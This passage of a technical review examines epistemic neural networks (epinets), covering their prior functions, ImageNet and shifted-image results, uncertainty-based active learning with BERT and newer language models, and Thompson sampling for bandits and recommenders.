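2. Draw a function from it for each of many index values.
3. Train the prior network to reproduce the matching function at each index value.
4. Freeze the prior and train the rest of the epinet on real data.

In tests on artificial functions with 1 to 64 input dimensions, this hardly affected marginal log loss but gave the best joint log loss of the epinet variants. The test functions came from the same kind of process as the pretraining data, so the result shows the benefit of a correct prior but not how easy it is to find one. A random prior built from cosine waves (random Fourier features) also beat a linear one.

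Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, trained networks on a one-dimensional function with clusters of training points separated by gaps. When the prior was a standard random network, which is the usual design, the uncertainty almost vanished in the gaps as well as at the training points. They attribute this to the prior being nearly a straight line across the whole range, so a trainable network that cancels it at two clusters tends to cancel it between them too. When the prior was made of cosine waves, the uncertainty remained in the gaps and grew with distance from the data.

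The cosine prior has an explicit *lengthscale*, which sets how quickly the prior changes with its input. In the version that Diaz-Bone and colleagues use, the prior's values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are one lengthscale apart and 0.01 when they are three lengthscales apart. A lengthscale is easier to reason about than the weights of a random network, but someone still has to choose it, and distance between inputs has to be meaningful. Distance between raw photographs is not very meaningful, since shifting an image by a few pixels changes almost every number in it. Distance between features is more meaningful if the features retain the relevant information.

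### When the features leave something out

If two photographs have identical features, the base network gives them the same scores, and the trainable part of the epinet gives them the same adjustments at every z. Training can't separate them, however many labels it uses. If the prior also takes only the features as input, the joint prediction treats the two as copies of one photograph, so a label for one would wrongly appear to settle the label of the other.

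The convolutional part of the ImageNet prior avoids this extreme because it takes the pixels as input and can make predictions for the two photographs vary differently with z. But its weights are random, so it responds to arbitrary differences between images, not specifically to those that matter for the label.

Medical imaging provides an example of such a loss. *CANDOR* (2026), which proposes a way to test frozen image networks before adding anything to them, describes experiments by Muthyala and colleagues on chest X-rays. They inserted small changes into the X-rays and trained simple classifiers on a frozen network's features. Classifiers that used the network's single summary of the whole image did no better than chance, while those that used its separate features for patches in the affected area detected the changes. An epinet given only the summary would have had the same problem,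 even though the information was present elsewhere in the network.

Ordinary training can also remove information that would show that an input is unfamiliar. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a classifier trained on images from a single domain, such as one type of scan, does not need to keep features that identify the domain, since they are the same for every training image. It finds that fine-tuning a broadly pretrained network on one domain also removes these features. An epinet added afterwards might give a confident prediction for an image from a different domain. Leaving the pretrained network unchanged preserves the domain information but may provide too little detail about the classes.

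In the most extreme case, known as *neural collapse*, the last-layer features of all training images in a class converge to a single point. For those images, the uncertainty estimates of an epinet on such features could vary between classes but not between images in the same class. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) argues that full collapse may not occur in standard training, so last-layer features often retain some differences within a class.

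Training the base and epinet together does not solve the problem if the stop-gradient stays in place, because training then does not push the base to keep information that only the epinet would use. Removing the stop-gradient would change this, but it could also make training less reliable, which the stop-gradient was meant to prevent.

A simpler option is to give the epinet more inputs. The definition allows it to use any of the base network's internal values, and on the *Neural Testbed* it receives the raw input alongside the last-layer features. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to choose a layer for a similar add-on. For each layer, the method measures how much of the variation in the features lies within classes rather than between them, and treats a share below 20% as a sign of collapse. It then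 attaches the uncertainty model to whichever uncollapsed layer best separates the classes. Earlier layers often output far more numbers than the last one, so the method first compresses their outputs. An epinet could use the same procedure without retraining the base network.

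## What epinets change in image classifiers, including on shifted images

Adding an epinet to an image classifier hardly changes its accuracy or marginal predictions, but it greatly improves its joint predictions. Osband and colleagues found this on artificial problems, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ImageNet. In each case they scored joint predictions by dyadic sampling with batches of ten.

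### Artificial problems and small photographs

On the *Neural Testbed*, the researchers compared the epinet with seven other methods, including dropout, linear hypermodels, and ensembles with and without prior functions. After tuning, all the methods made marginal predictions of similar quality. The epinet's joint loss was much lower than that of an ordinary ensemble of 100 networks, although the epinet and its base together have only about 1.7 times as many weights as one of those networks for problems with two-dimensional inputs, and 1.9 times as many for those with 100 dimensions. Its lead over ensembles with prior functions is less clear. In an earlier draft, Osband and colleagues called the epinet competitive with the best methods while using a small fraction of their computation.

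The Testbed provides the cleanest evidence for the epinet, because it draws a fresh label for every copy of an input, which penalises a model that treats all its uncertainty as epistemic. But it also favours the epinet in one respect, because the epinet's prior function there consists of eight small random networks of the same general type as the networks that generate the labels.

For the two CIFAR datasets, the researchers trained ResNets with 18 to 110 layers and ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18s. They froze the single ResNets and added epinets with an index of 20 numbers. The epinets gave no particular advantage in error or marginal loss, but their joint losses were far lower than those of even the largest ensembles. The researchers did not tune temperature, so this advantage probably does not depend on the cold temperatures that lower joint loss on ImageNet.

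### The ImageNet comparison

Osband and colleagues trained ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers on ImageNet and added an epinet to each. They also trained 100 ResNet-50s from different random starting points and grouped them into ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. They tuned the learning rate, weight decay and temperature on ResNet-50 and used the same settings for the larger networks.

With or without an epinet, the ResNets misclassified roughly 21% to 23% of the test images and had marginal losses of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. A ResNet-50 with an epinet had a much lower joint loss than the ensemble of 100, even though it has between 31 and 35 million weights and the ensemble has about 2.6 billion.

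A plain ResNet's joint prediction is the product of its marginal predictions, so its joint loss over the ten places in a batch is ten times its marginal loss, or about 9 nats for ResNet-50 and 8 for ResNet-200. An epinet lowers ResNet-50's joint loss to a little over 4 nats. For a typical batch, this raises the probability of the correct combination of labels about a hundredfold.

Suppose a model had the same marginal predictions as ResNet-50 but gave all copies of an image the same label in every draw. It would have only two labels to guess per batch, so its joint loss would be about 1.8 nats. The epinet's result is about two thirds of the way from 9 to 1.8 nats. A "cheating" classifier that reuses one random label for every copy of an image would also reach 1.8.

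Some of the epinet's gain might also come from its frozen prior, a random function that is never trained. Suppose a network scores the correct one of two labels 1 point above the other, giving it a probability of 0.73. The prior raises this gap by 2 points in half of the draws and lowers it by 2 in the other half. For five copies of the image, the joint loss falls from 1.57 to 0.93, even though the variation is pure noise, but the marginal loss rises from 0.31 to 0.49. The epinet leaves marginal loss almost unchanged on ImageNet, which suggests that training removes much of the harmful variation. Testing a ResNet with only the frozen prior would show how much training contributes, but the published ablations do not include this test.

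The epinet clearly needs less compute than an ensemble, but the ImageNet results do not separate the benefit of prior functions from that of the epinet's design. The ImageNet ensembles had no prior functions, which had greatly improved ensembles on CIFAR-10.

### Four tuned rivals

Osband and colleagues also tested four established methods that get varied predictions from a single network. They tuned each one to minimize joint loss without making its marginal loss worse than the published figure.

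| Method | Source of variation | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MIMO (multi-input multi-output) | Several subnetworks trained inside one network | Better marginal predictions than a plain ResNet, but no further joint benefit |
| Dropout | Random units switched off, with ten passes per prediction | Slightly better marginal loss and noticeably better joint loss, but worse than an ensemble of similar computing cost |
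| SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) | An approximate Gaussian process as the last layer | Clearly less accurate; joint loss worse than that of an ensemble of ten, even with an extra temperature setting |
| Heteroscedastic | Random noise added to the scores, in amounts that depend on the image | Joint loss close to that of the ensemble of 100 |

None of the four matched the epinet. The heteroscedastic model came closest, which is surprising because its designers meant its noise to represent aleatoric uncertainty in datasets with unreliable labels. However, if all ten places in a batch share the same noise draw, the noise acts as an epistemic index, and Osband and colleagues point out that the model can then be written as a form of epinet. With fresh noise for every place, its joint loss would be ten times its marginal loss, as for a plain ResNet.

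A method designed to model unreliable labels therefore did about as well as 100 networks on a test of epistemic uncertainty. This suggests that the score depends heavily on whether copies of an image share a random draw, and less on what the randomness was meant to represent. Sharing draws does not explain everything, since the epinet still did significantly better than the heteroscedastic model. The researchers say they would like to better understand how the two methods are related.

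### Would a better base network be enough?

Larger ResNets have lower marginal and joint losses, with or without an epinet. But a plain network's joint loss can fall only in proportion to its marginal loss. To match the joint loss of a ResNet-50 with an epinet, a plain network would need a marginal loss of a little over 0.4, about half that of ResNet-200, which is already about twice the size of ResNet-50 and its epinet combined.

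An epinet would have less to improve in a much better classifier. A model that links copies completely reduces the ten unknown labels in a batch to two, so it can gain at most eight times its marginal loss. That limit is about 7 nats for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but only about 1.6 nats on CIFAR-10, where marginal losses are roughly 0.2.

A better base network reduces the absolute benefit of an epinet, but a plain network's joint loss can still be up to five times higher than necessary. The reduction matters for decisions, because multiplying marginal predictions does little harm when they are nearly certain and correct. An epinet then helps mainly on images for which the classifier's predictions are still uncertain or wrong.

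These experiments cover only ResNets trained on ImageNet, so they do not show what an epinet would add to a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on a much larger collection. Such a network might have a lower marginal loss, which would leave less to gain, but its features might also be more informative inputs for the epinet. The ensembles contained only ResNet-50s, so it is unclear how an ensemble of larger networks would compare.

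### Tests on shifted images

Classifiers in use often receive images unlike those in their training data. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, from the same team, tests the ImageNet models on three collections of such images:

- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs of known classes, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.
- **ImageNet-O** contains photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
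- **ImageNet-C** contains ImageNet test images with artificial damage, such as noise or blur, of 16 types and at five levels of severity.

The researchers compared the epinets with their base ResNets and with ensembles of up to 30 ResNet-50s. For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, they restricted the models to 200 classes, chosen so that a mistake would be serious. They used the trained networks from the original experiments, so the study is not an independent replication. It also does not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

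On ImageNet-A, the epinets improved joint loss by a wide margin, but their accuracy stayed below 10%, about the same as the base ResNets'. They improved calibration and slightly improved marginal loss, though a larger ResNet reduced marginal loss by a similar amount. Larger ensembles were no more accurate than small ones, perhaps because all their particles were ResNet-50s, the type of network the images were selected to fool.

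The researchers describe the models' confidence on ImageNet-A as reasonable because the average probability of the chosen label was only 34% to 42%. But accuracy was below 10%, so that average was at least 24 percentage points too high. Each model was extremely overconfident, giving a wrong label a probability above 95%, on fewer than 5% of the images. The epinets did this less often than the ResNets.

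On ImageNet-C, the epinets had about the same error and marginal loss as their base ResNets, slightly better calibration, and again far lower joint loss. All the models became less confident as the images became more corrupted, although none had trained on corrupted images, so even a plain ResNet's confidence gives some warning of this kind of shift.

The main comparisons did not use temperature scaling, so the joint gains on shifted images do not depend on a cold temperature. Tuning the temperature on ordinary ImageNet images made every model's predictions worse on ImageNet-A, and made those of the ResNets and epinets worse on ImageNet-C too.

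The researchers conclude that epinets may be useful but are "far from the complete solution".

### Better joint predictions of wrong answers

Joint loss can improve greatly even on images that the network almost always misclassifies, because it depends partly on how well a model would predict further labels for an image after seeing one label. A model can get better at this without recognising the image.

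Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 2% on each of two photographs, and the test repeats each photograph five times. If the model treats the copies as independent, its joint loss is 39.1 nats. Suppose instead that the correct label gets 11% in a tenth of the draws and 1% in the rest, independently for the two photographs. The average is still 2%, so the marginal loss is the same, but the joint loss falls to 26.7 nats.

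The model in this example reduces its loss by more than 12 nats, yet a wrong label could still have the highest probability in every draw. If the model learned the correct label of one copy, its probability for that label on the next copy would rise from 2% to 6.5%. After four copies, it would still be only 11%. The loss on difficult images starts so high that even weak links between copies can reduce it by many nats.

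An epinet provides such links wherever its predictions vary with the index. The improvement on ImageNet-A shows that the epinet's predictions vary usefully on these images, but it doesn't show that the epinet can identify the images as unusual.

### Images from outside the known classes

The task on ImageNet-O is to separate its photographs from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Joint loss cannot measure performance here because none of the known labels is correct for the ImageNet-O photographs. The researchers ranked all the photographs by the highest probability that a model gave to any label, treating low values as a sign of unfamiliarity. They scored this ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the low-ranked photographs include most of the unfamiliar ones and few ordinary ones.

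The epinets were better than the ResNets at telling the unfamiliar photographs in ImageNet-O from ordinary ones, and the ResNets were better than the ensembles, but even the epinets were not much better than a random ranking. The ResNets and ensembles were more confident on average about the unfamiliar photographs than about the ordinary ones. The test is hard by design, because ImageNet-O consists of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had confidently assigned them to a known class.

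The researchers suggest, but did not test, a reason why the models were more overconfident on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. Photographs in ImageNet-A show known classes, so a network may partly recognise the right features even when other features mislead it, and this conflict lowers its confidence. Photographs in ImageNet-O belong to none of the known classes, so they have no right features to conflict with the misleading ones.

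Larger base networks helped somewhat. With more layers, ResNets and epinets were more confident about ordinary photographs and less confident about unfamiliar ones.

The ranking used predictions averaged over draws of the index, so it ignored the variation between draws that distinguishes an epinet from an ordinary network. Suppose a model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9 in every draw for a familiar photograph. For an unfamiliar one, it gives its preferred label a probability of 1 in nine draws out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Both average 0.9, so they rank the same, although only the second prediction varies. Ranking photographs by variation between draws would separate them, but the study did not test this, so its results leave open whether an epinet could detect unfamiliar images better than a ResNet.

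However, the improvement will probably be limited, for two reasons. First, predictions can vary only slightly between draws when average confidence is high. If a label has an average probability of 0.99, the variance between draws cannot exceed 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for an average of 0.5. Second, the epinet depends on the ResNet's features. If these are nearly the same for an unfamiliar photograph as for a known class, most of any difference in variation would have to come from the random convolutional part of the prior.

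In the image experiments, when one of the known labels is correct, an epinet is much better than a plain network at representing how learning the label of one copy of an image should change the prediction for another copy. It cannot express the possibility that none of the labels applies, because the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1 in every draw. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than DeepMind's description of its code as "a library for neural networks that know what they don't know".

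The researchers think the models need stronger prior information about unusual inputs. They suggest training on altered copies of images or altering the epinet's input features. Ordinary networks can also train on altered images, so any resulting improvement in detection would not be specific to epinets. But for an epinet, the same training could also improve joint predictions.

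## Choosing which examples to label

An active learning program scores the unlabelled inputs, requests labels for those with the highest scores, trains on them and repeats. The aim is to reach a given accuracy on new examples with as few labels as possible, so inputs that are merely ambiguous should score low.

### Four ways to score an input

Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, compared four scores. Entropy and margin need only the marginal prediction, so they also work with an ordinary network:

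entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), summed over the labels c

margin = p(second most likely label) − p(most likely label)

Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, and margin is highest when the two most likely labels have the same probability. BALD (short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement) and variance also use the predictions p(c | z) at different values of the epistemic index z:

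BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions at each z

variance = Σ average over z of (p(c | z) − p(c))², summed over the labels c

Here are the scores for four yes-or-no questions:

| Probability of "yes" | Entropy | Margin | BALD | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every z | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for half of the draws of z, 0 for the rest | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
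| 0.8 for half of the draws, 0.2 for the rest | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 1 for a tenth of the draws, 0 for the rest | 0.33 | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Entropy and margin give the top three questions equal scores, because the marginal prediction for each is 50%. BALD is 0 for the question that z does not affect and ln 2 (about 0.69), the maximum for two labels, for the one whose answer z determines. The bottom two questions have the same variance, but BALD is higher for the one where a small share of the draws gives a different answer with certainty.

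Computing the variance requires only a joint prediction of order 2. The average of p(c | z)² is the probability that two copies of the input both get label c. The variance is therefore the measure that Johnson and colleagues use, summed over the labels.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* interprets BALD as an estimate of both how far a prediction's entropy would fall with unlimited data and how much one more label would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. In the paper's experiments, BALD selected better examples than entropy did, although entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall. A score that selects good examples therefore may not measure epistemic uncertainty accurately.

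### The synthetic test

Osband and colleagues mix selection with training. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a set of candidates at random from the training data.
2. Score them and keep the highest-scoring ones.
3. Reveal the labels of any that do not have one yet.
4. Train on the chosen examples.

They first tried this on a version of the *Neural Testbed* with ten-dimensional inputs, 200 training examples, 1,000 test examples and ten random seeds. At each step, they scored all 200 examples and chose one. They compared the results with those of a network trained in the ordinary way on random subsets containing 1% to 100% of the data, with settings tuned separately for each subset.

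The epinet matched this baseline with far fewer labels whether it used BALD or variance, and the results for the two scores were statistically indistinguishable. Entropy and margin did significantly worse, with or without an epinet. With variance as the score, the epinet did better than an ensemble, which did better than dropout.

### BERT with half the labels

The main experiment used BERT, a 2018 language model with just over 100 million parameters, and eight classification tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. The largest dataset is MNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Osband and colleagues attached a small epinet with a ten-number index to BERT's last hidden layer. At each step, they scored 40 candidates and trained on four. They tuned every method on MNLI, kept those settings for the other tasks, and ran three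 seeds per task.

On MNLI, the epinet with variance scoring matched the accuracy of BERT trained on the full dataset after about half the labels, and its final accuracy was higher. Averaged across all the tasks, it also needed about half the labels, with either BALD or variance. MNLI has about 390,000 training examples, so half is nearly 200,000 labels, far more than most projects could collect. The result is little evidence of how much the method helps with the first few hundred labels, when good choices would be most valuable.

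Two controls show that the epinet helps by improving the choice of examples. An epinet with random selection did not match the full-data baseline on many of the tasks. BERT trained with an epinet in the ordinary way on random subsets of MNLI was also no more accurate than BERT alone.

However, some of the gap between the two epinets may come from repeated training on the same examples. A step can pick examples that already have labels, which adds nothing to the label count. If a score keeps selecting the same examples, the epinet gets more training steps per label than it would with random selection. The tuned baseline does not share random selection's disadvantage, because it could make up to ten passes through its data.

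### How much of the gain is epistemic?

The baseline also had an advantage no real project would have, because the researchers picked the best training step, batch size and learning rate for each subset in hindsight. They intended it as an upper limit for methods that do not choose their data, which makes the epinet's saving more convincing.

The comparison with entropy and margin is less fair. The summary statistic is the number of labels a method needs to match the full-data baseline, expressed as a ratio and averaged geometrically over the tasks. With ordinary BERT, entropy and margin never matched the baseline on MNLI, which makes their ratio on that task, and therefore their average, infinite. A method that narrowly misses the baseline on one task gets the same average as a method that fails on every task, even if it halves the labels needed on all the others. Entropy and margin did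 save a reasonable number of labels on some of the other tasks.

An experiment in the paper's appendix changes the picture further. When the researchers used entropy or margin with an epinet instead of ordinary BERT, both scores beat the baseline on MNLI, though variance did better still. The definition of BALD suggests why:

entropy = BALD + average entropy of the predictions at each z.

For ordinary BERT, the BALD term is zero, so entropy measures only what the model represents as ambiguity. For an epinet, entropy also includes epistemic uncertainty. The large gap between an epinet with variance and BERT with entropy therefore overstates the importance of the score, because the models differ too. A fair test of the score compares variance and entropy on the same epinet. That gap was smaller, and it was measured on three seeds of one task.

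Osband and colleagues also give two explanations that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they suggest that entropy and margin level off early on MNLI because these methods select noisy examples. In the appendix, they say that entropy with an epinet does well because MNLI has no noisy labels, so high entropy usually goes with high epistemic uncertainty.

Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, although Gleave and Irving had earlier found ensembles unhelpful for language reward models (discussed below). The best ensemble had ten particles. One with 30 did no better, but the researchers drew only ten values of the index, so they did not fully test it. The epinet was ahead on MNLI, but across the whole benchmark its distinct advantage is that it needs less computation. Making ten draws for each of 40 candidates takes 40 passes through BERT with an epinet, compared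 with 400 for ten full copies of BERT. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) also limits computation, by using an ensemble of LoRA adapters on one frozen model.

Even with an epinet, selecting examples saves labels but not computation. Training on an example takes about three times as much computation as making a prediction for it, so a step that scores 40 candidates and trains on four of them takes roughly four times as much computation as one that only trains on four. This is worthwhile if experts have to supply the labels, but not if the labels already exist.

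The researchers acknowledge that BERT was already small when the paper appeared. They expected the result to carry over to larger models but did not test this. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it provides little evidence about today's language models.

### Labels that help with other inputs

BALD measures how much a label would reveal about z, whether or not this helps with any other input. Suppose two candidates each have a BALD score of 0.69. One is a garbled sentence, and the part of z that determines its label affects nothing else. The other has the same unknown label as half of the inputs the model will receive later. BALD ranks the two equally, even though only the second is worth labeling.

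*Expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, separates them. It measures how much learning a candidate's label would reduce the model's uncertainty, on average, about the labels of the inputs it will face. In the example, EPIG is 0 for the garbled sentence and 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35 for the other candidate. Computing it requires joint predictions for pairs of different inputs. An epinet can supply these, though Osband and colleagues did not try EPIG. In *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (2024), which used features from pretrained networks, EPIG convincingly beat random selection in some tests where BALD did not.

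Choosing several examples at once creates a related problem. If four of the 40 candidates are near-copies with the same high score, the program may request all four labels when one would do. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, warn that taking the top-scoring inputs as a batch can sharply reduce performance, and they develop a batch version of EPIG to avoid this. The BERT experiment scored each candidate alone, which is odd for a method built on joint predictions. The harm was probably small, because 40 random examples from a large dataset rarely include near-copies and the model updated after every four labels.

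### Sentiment in four languages

Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025), in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, tested epinets on BERT-type models in Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. The models had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, with a third class in Slovak and Turkish. The researchers combined epinets with entropy, BALD or variance scores, with clustering (grouping similar texts and sampling from every group), and with schedules that changed how much data each pass used. They ran each combination three times. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the best combination, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

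| Language | Dataset size | F1, ordinary | F1, best combination | Share of training data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 30,000 | 70.98 | 71.83 | 99.1% |
| Maltese | 851 | 82.08 | 86.10 | 72.4% |
| Icelandic | 25,000 | 77.89 | 80.06 | 93.4% |
| Turkish | 25,000 | 91.06 | 92.16 | 81.9% |

The gains were statistically significant except in Slovak. But the right-hand columns show the best of many combinations, and choosing the best after seeing the results exaggerates the gain. The Maltese test set has only about 170 texts, so a four-point improvement corresponds to about seven texts.

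These results give little reason to prefer epistemic scores. Averaged over all languages and settings, the improvement over the baseline was 2.28% with entropy, 2.32% with BALD and 2.26% with variance. The best combination used entropy in Slovak and Icelandic, and BALD in Maltese and Turkish. BALD used somewhat less data on average, though, at 88% compared with 92% for entropy.

Models with an epinet improved by 2.39% on average and models without one by 1.89%, but these averages cover different scores for choosing texts. The models without an epinet used only entropy and a weaker score, distance from the cluster centre, while those with an epinet also used BALD and variance. When Kubík and colleagues changed one component at a time in Turkish, adding an epinet raised the F1 score only slightly, from 91.06 with ordinary fine-tuning to 91.14, while repeated clustering gave 91.85.

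### When the answer is a number

For regression, the usual epistemic score is the variance of the mean prediction across draws of z, which can miss important disagreements between draws. Suppose one draw predicts +1 or −1 with equal probability, and another predicts a bell curve around 0 with a variance of 1. The two predictions have the same mean and variance, so the score is zero, even though a few measurements would show which is right.

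*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) extends the ENN framework to multimodal regression by adding a second random index for aleatoric uncertainty. The original index, z, selects a hypothesis, and the second produces the randomness within it. The paper's score approximates BALD for continuous outputs. The exact value has no simple formula, so the score is a lower bound on the entropy of the average prediction minus an upper bound on the entropy averaged over z. It therefore never exceeds the true value.

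A high score therefore guarantees that an input is informative, but an input with a low score may be informative too. If all the networks predict the same single bell curve in 20 dimensions, the true value is 0, but the formula gives about −3.1 nats. The error can change the ranking of inputs because it depends partly on how much the parts of each prediction overlap, which varies between inputs.

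The experiments used ensembles of eight networks, not an epinet. Each started with 100 labels, chose more from a pool of 50,000 inputs and ran with five seeds. These are the final log losses on three simulated problems, where lower is better:

| Selection method | Synthetic mixture | Particles in two wells | Competing phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-information bound | 31.1 | 71 | 1.99 |
| Variance | Worse than the bound | 122 | 2.06 |
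| Core-Set | 30.6 | 304 | 1.99 |
| Random | Worse than the bound | 518 | 2.21 |

Core-Set ignores uncertainty and spreads its choices evenly over the model's features. It did as well as the new score on two of the problems, where you can tell from the inputs themselves which regions have several possible outcomes. The new score clearly beat it on the third, which simulates particles that noise can push from one valley to another. All three problems are artificial and were built to have several possible outcomes per input, the situation in which the new score should do best.

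### Tests on current language models

Studies of newer language models have used other sources of epistemic uncertainty. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL to match a plotted curve with one of four formulas. They started with ten randomly chosen labeled examples and added ten per round, retraining from scratch each time. They chose the added examples by BALD for methods that put a probability distribution over LoRA adapters, and by entropy for ordinary adapters.

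All the Bayesian methods except the Laplace approximation had a lower log loss than the ordinary adapters. The Laplace approximation estimates the distribution from the curvature of the loss and may do this poorly with so few examples. The researchers describe no run with random selection, so the lower log loss may not be due to better choices of examples. In a separate test with fixed training sets, Samplawski and colleagues found that Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates when data were scarce. The same advantage could lower the log loss here even if BALD chose examples no better than chance.

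Random selection is a strong baseline when researchers include it. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three multiple-choice datasets, using five measures of difficulty to choose the examples. Random subsets often did as well or better. With half of the data, most methods, including random selection, came close to full-data accuracy. On datasets like these, matching full-data performance with half the labels would not show that a selection method is better than random selection.

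Pandia and colleagues attribute this to coverage, since the hardest examples tend to come from a narrow part of the data. Their alternative sorts the examples into clusters by the model's own features and takes one from each. On the three question sets it was about level with random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a varied collection of instructions, it did better:

| Benchmark, share of data used | Coverage | Random | All data |
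|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge), 5% | 62.6 | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| BBH (hard reasoning), 5% | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.5 |
| HumanEval (programming), 25% | 40.2 | 37.5 | 45.9 |

They also report that subsets with better coverage gave higher accuracy, with absolute correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But these correlations overstate the effect of coverage itself, because they pool subsets of very different sizes, and larger subsets naturally have both better coverage and higher accuracy.

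None of the five measures is an epistemic score like the one an epinet gives. The closest is variability, which is how much the probability of the correct answer changes during training, so computing it requires the label in advance. The researchers also computed every measure once, before selection began, whereas active learning updates its scores as the model learns. Their results are evidence of the risk of selecting hard examples, but only indirect evidence about BALD.

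Selecting examples by uncertainty works better when the language model is frozen and only a small classifier is trained. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on ten text classification tasks, including MNLI, using features from seven models. Entropy, margin and BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, beat other methods in 62% to 74% of pairwise comparisons on average, while Core-Set won only 15%. Margin did best on easy tasks, and entropy and BADGE did best on harder ones. The study did not include BALD, but its results show that marginal scores are much more competitive than the infinite ratios in the BERT experiment suggest.

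*KA2L* (Yin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asks a model that writes free text the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. It then trains the model on the questions it answers inconsistently. The paper reports that, across nine open models, the method matched full fine-tuning with about half the labelling and computation, and did better than Core-Set and BADGE. But the method also generates new questions similar to the ones the model fails, so selection may not explain the whole gain. Because the score is marginal, high entropy does not always mean that the model has something to learn. A model asked to name a French city, for example, could give five different correct answers.

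The evidence for BALD is no stronger on preference data, where people compare two answers. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that BALD did no better than random selection on Reddit summaries, whatever the size of the model, though it helped on news articles unlike the training data. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) also found little or no gain from active selection when models keep generating new answers to compare.

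## Exploration in bandits, recommendation and reinforcement learning

An active learning program can ask for the label of any example in its pool. A program that recommends videos or controls a robot learns only about the actions it takes, and a poor choice costs it reward straight away. Thompson sampling deals with this by acting on one plausible guess at a time, and an epinet can supply the guesses. Each decision has four steps:

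1. Draw one value of the epistemic index z.
2. Compute f(x, z) for every available action x, using the same z for all of them.
3. Take the action with the highest value.
4. Observe the reward, store it and train the network a little further.

Suppose a program draws a number z from a standard Gaussian and shows whichever of two videos has the higher estimated click rate. The estimate for a popular video is 5% at every z, and the estimate for a new video is 4% plus 2 percentage points times z. The program shows the new video whenever z exceeds 0.5, which happens 31% of the time. If more data narrow the spread to 0.5 points and leave the average at 4%, the program shows it only when z exceeds 2, which happens 2% of the time. A *greedy* program, which always picks the highest average, would never show the new video, so it could not discover that the video's true click rate was, say, 7%.

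Using the same z for all actions keeps their values consistent. Suppose the values of 1,000 new videos all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether users like a new format. A single draw of z raises or lowers all of them together. With a separate draw for each video, at least one would almost always get a very high value, and the program would explore far too much.

The regret bound discussed earlier covers a variant that simulates future rewards, so the case for this simpler version rests on experiments. (The next section covers preference learning, where Asghari and colleagues use an epistemic neural network to choose which answers people compare.)

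### The neural bandit

The main test is in *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, which the DeepMind team published in 2023. An agent chooses among 1,000 actions, each described by 100 random numbers. A hidden random network turns the chosen action's numbers into the probability that the agent gets a reward of 1 rather than 0. The researchers compared six agents over 50,000 steps and 30 runs: an ordinary network, an ordinary ensemble, dropout, a linear hypermodel, an ensemble with prior functions, and an epinet. They tuned the weight decay separately for each agent.

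The epinet had the lowest total regret and was ahead at every stage. It also needed orders of magnitude less computation than the large ensembles.

The researchers then checked whether agents' prediction scores on the *Neural Testbed* correlated with their performance in the bandit. The correlation was −0.01 (interval −0.23 to 0.21) for marginal scores and 0.73 (0.65 to 0.81) for joint scores. This agrees with the earlier bandit experiment on the Testbed, which did not include an epinet.

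These intervals are too narrow, because the data points are repeated runs of only six agents. The prior functions may also explain part of the correlation. As on the Testbed, the epinet's prior closely matches the process that generates the data, and such a prior improves both joint predictions and exploration. That would produce a correlation even if better joint predictions did not themselves improve the decisions.

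### News, videos and thumbnails

Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, tried epinets on recorded data from two real services. The first dataset comes from Microsoft's news site and lists the articles each user saw and clicked. At each step, a method picked one of the articles the user had actually seen, so the researchers could look up the result. The second contains nearly complete feedback from 1,411 users on 3,327 short videos. The table shows how many thousand recommendations each method needed to reach a set standard, using the best of several network designs for each:

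| Method | News: 20% click rate | Videos: average rating of 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Never | Not reported |
| Greedy with occasional random choices | Never | 4.5 |
| Neural LinUCB (adds a bonus for uncertainty) | 268 | 4.0 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 142 | 2.4 |
| Epinet | 145 | 2.1 |
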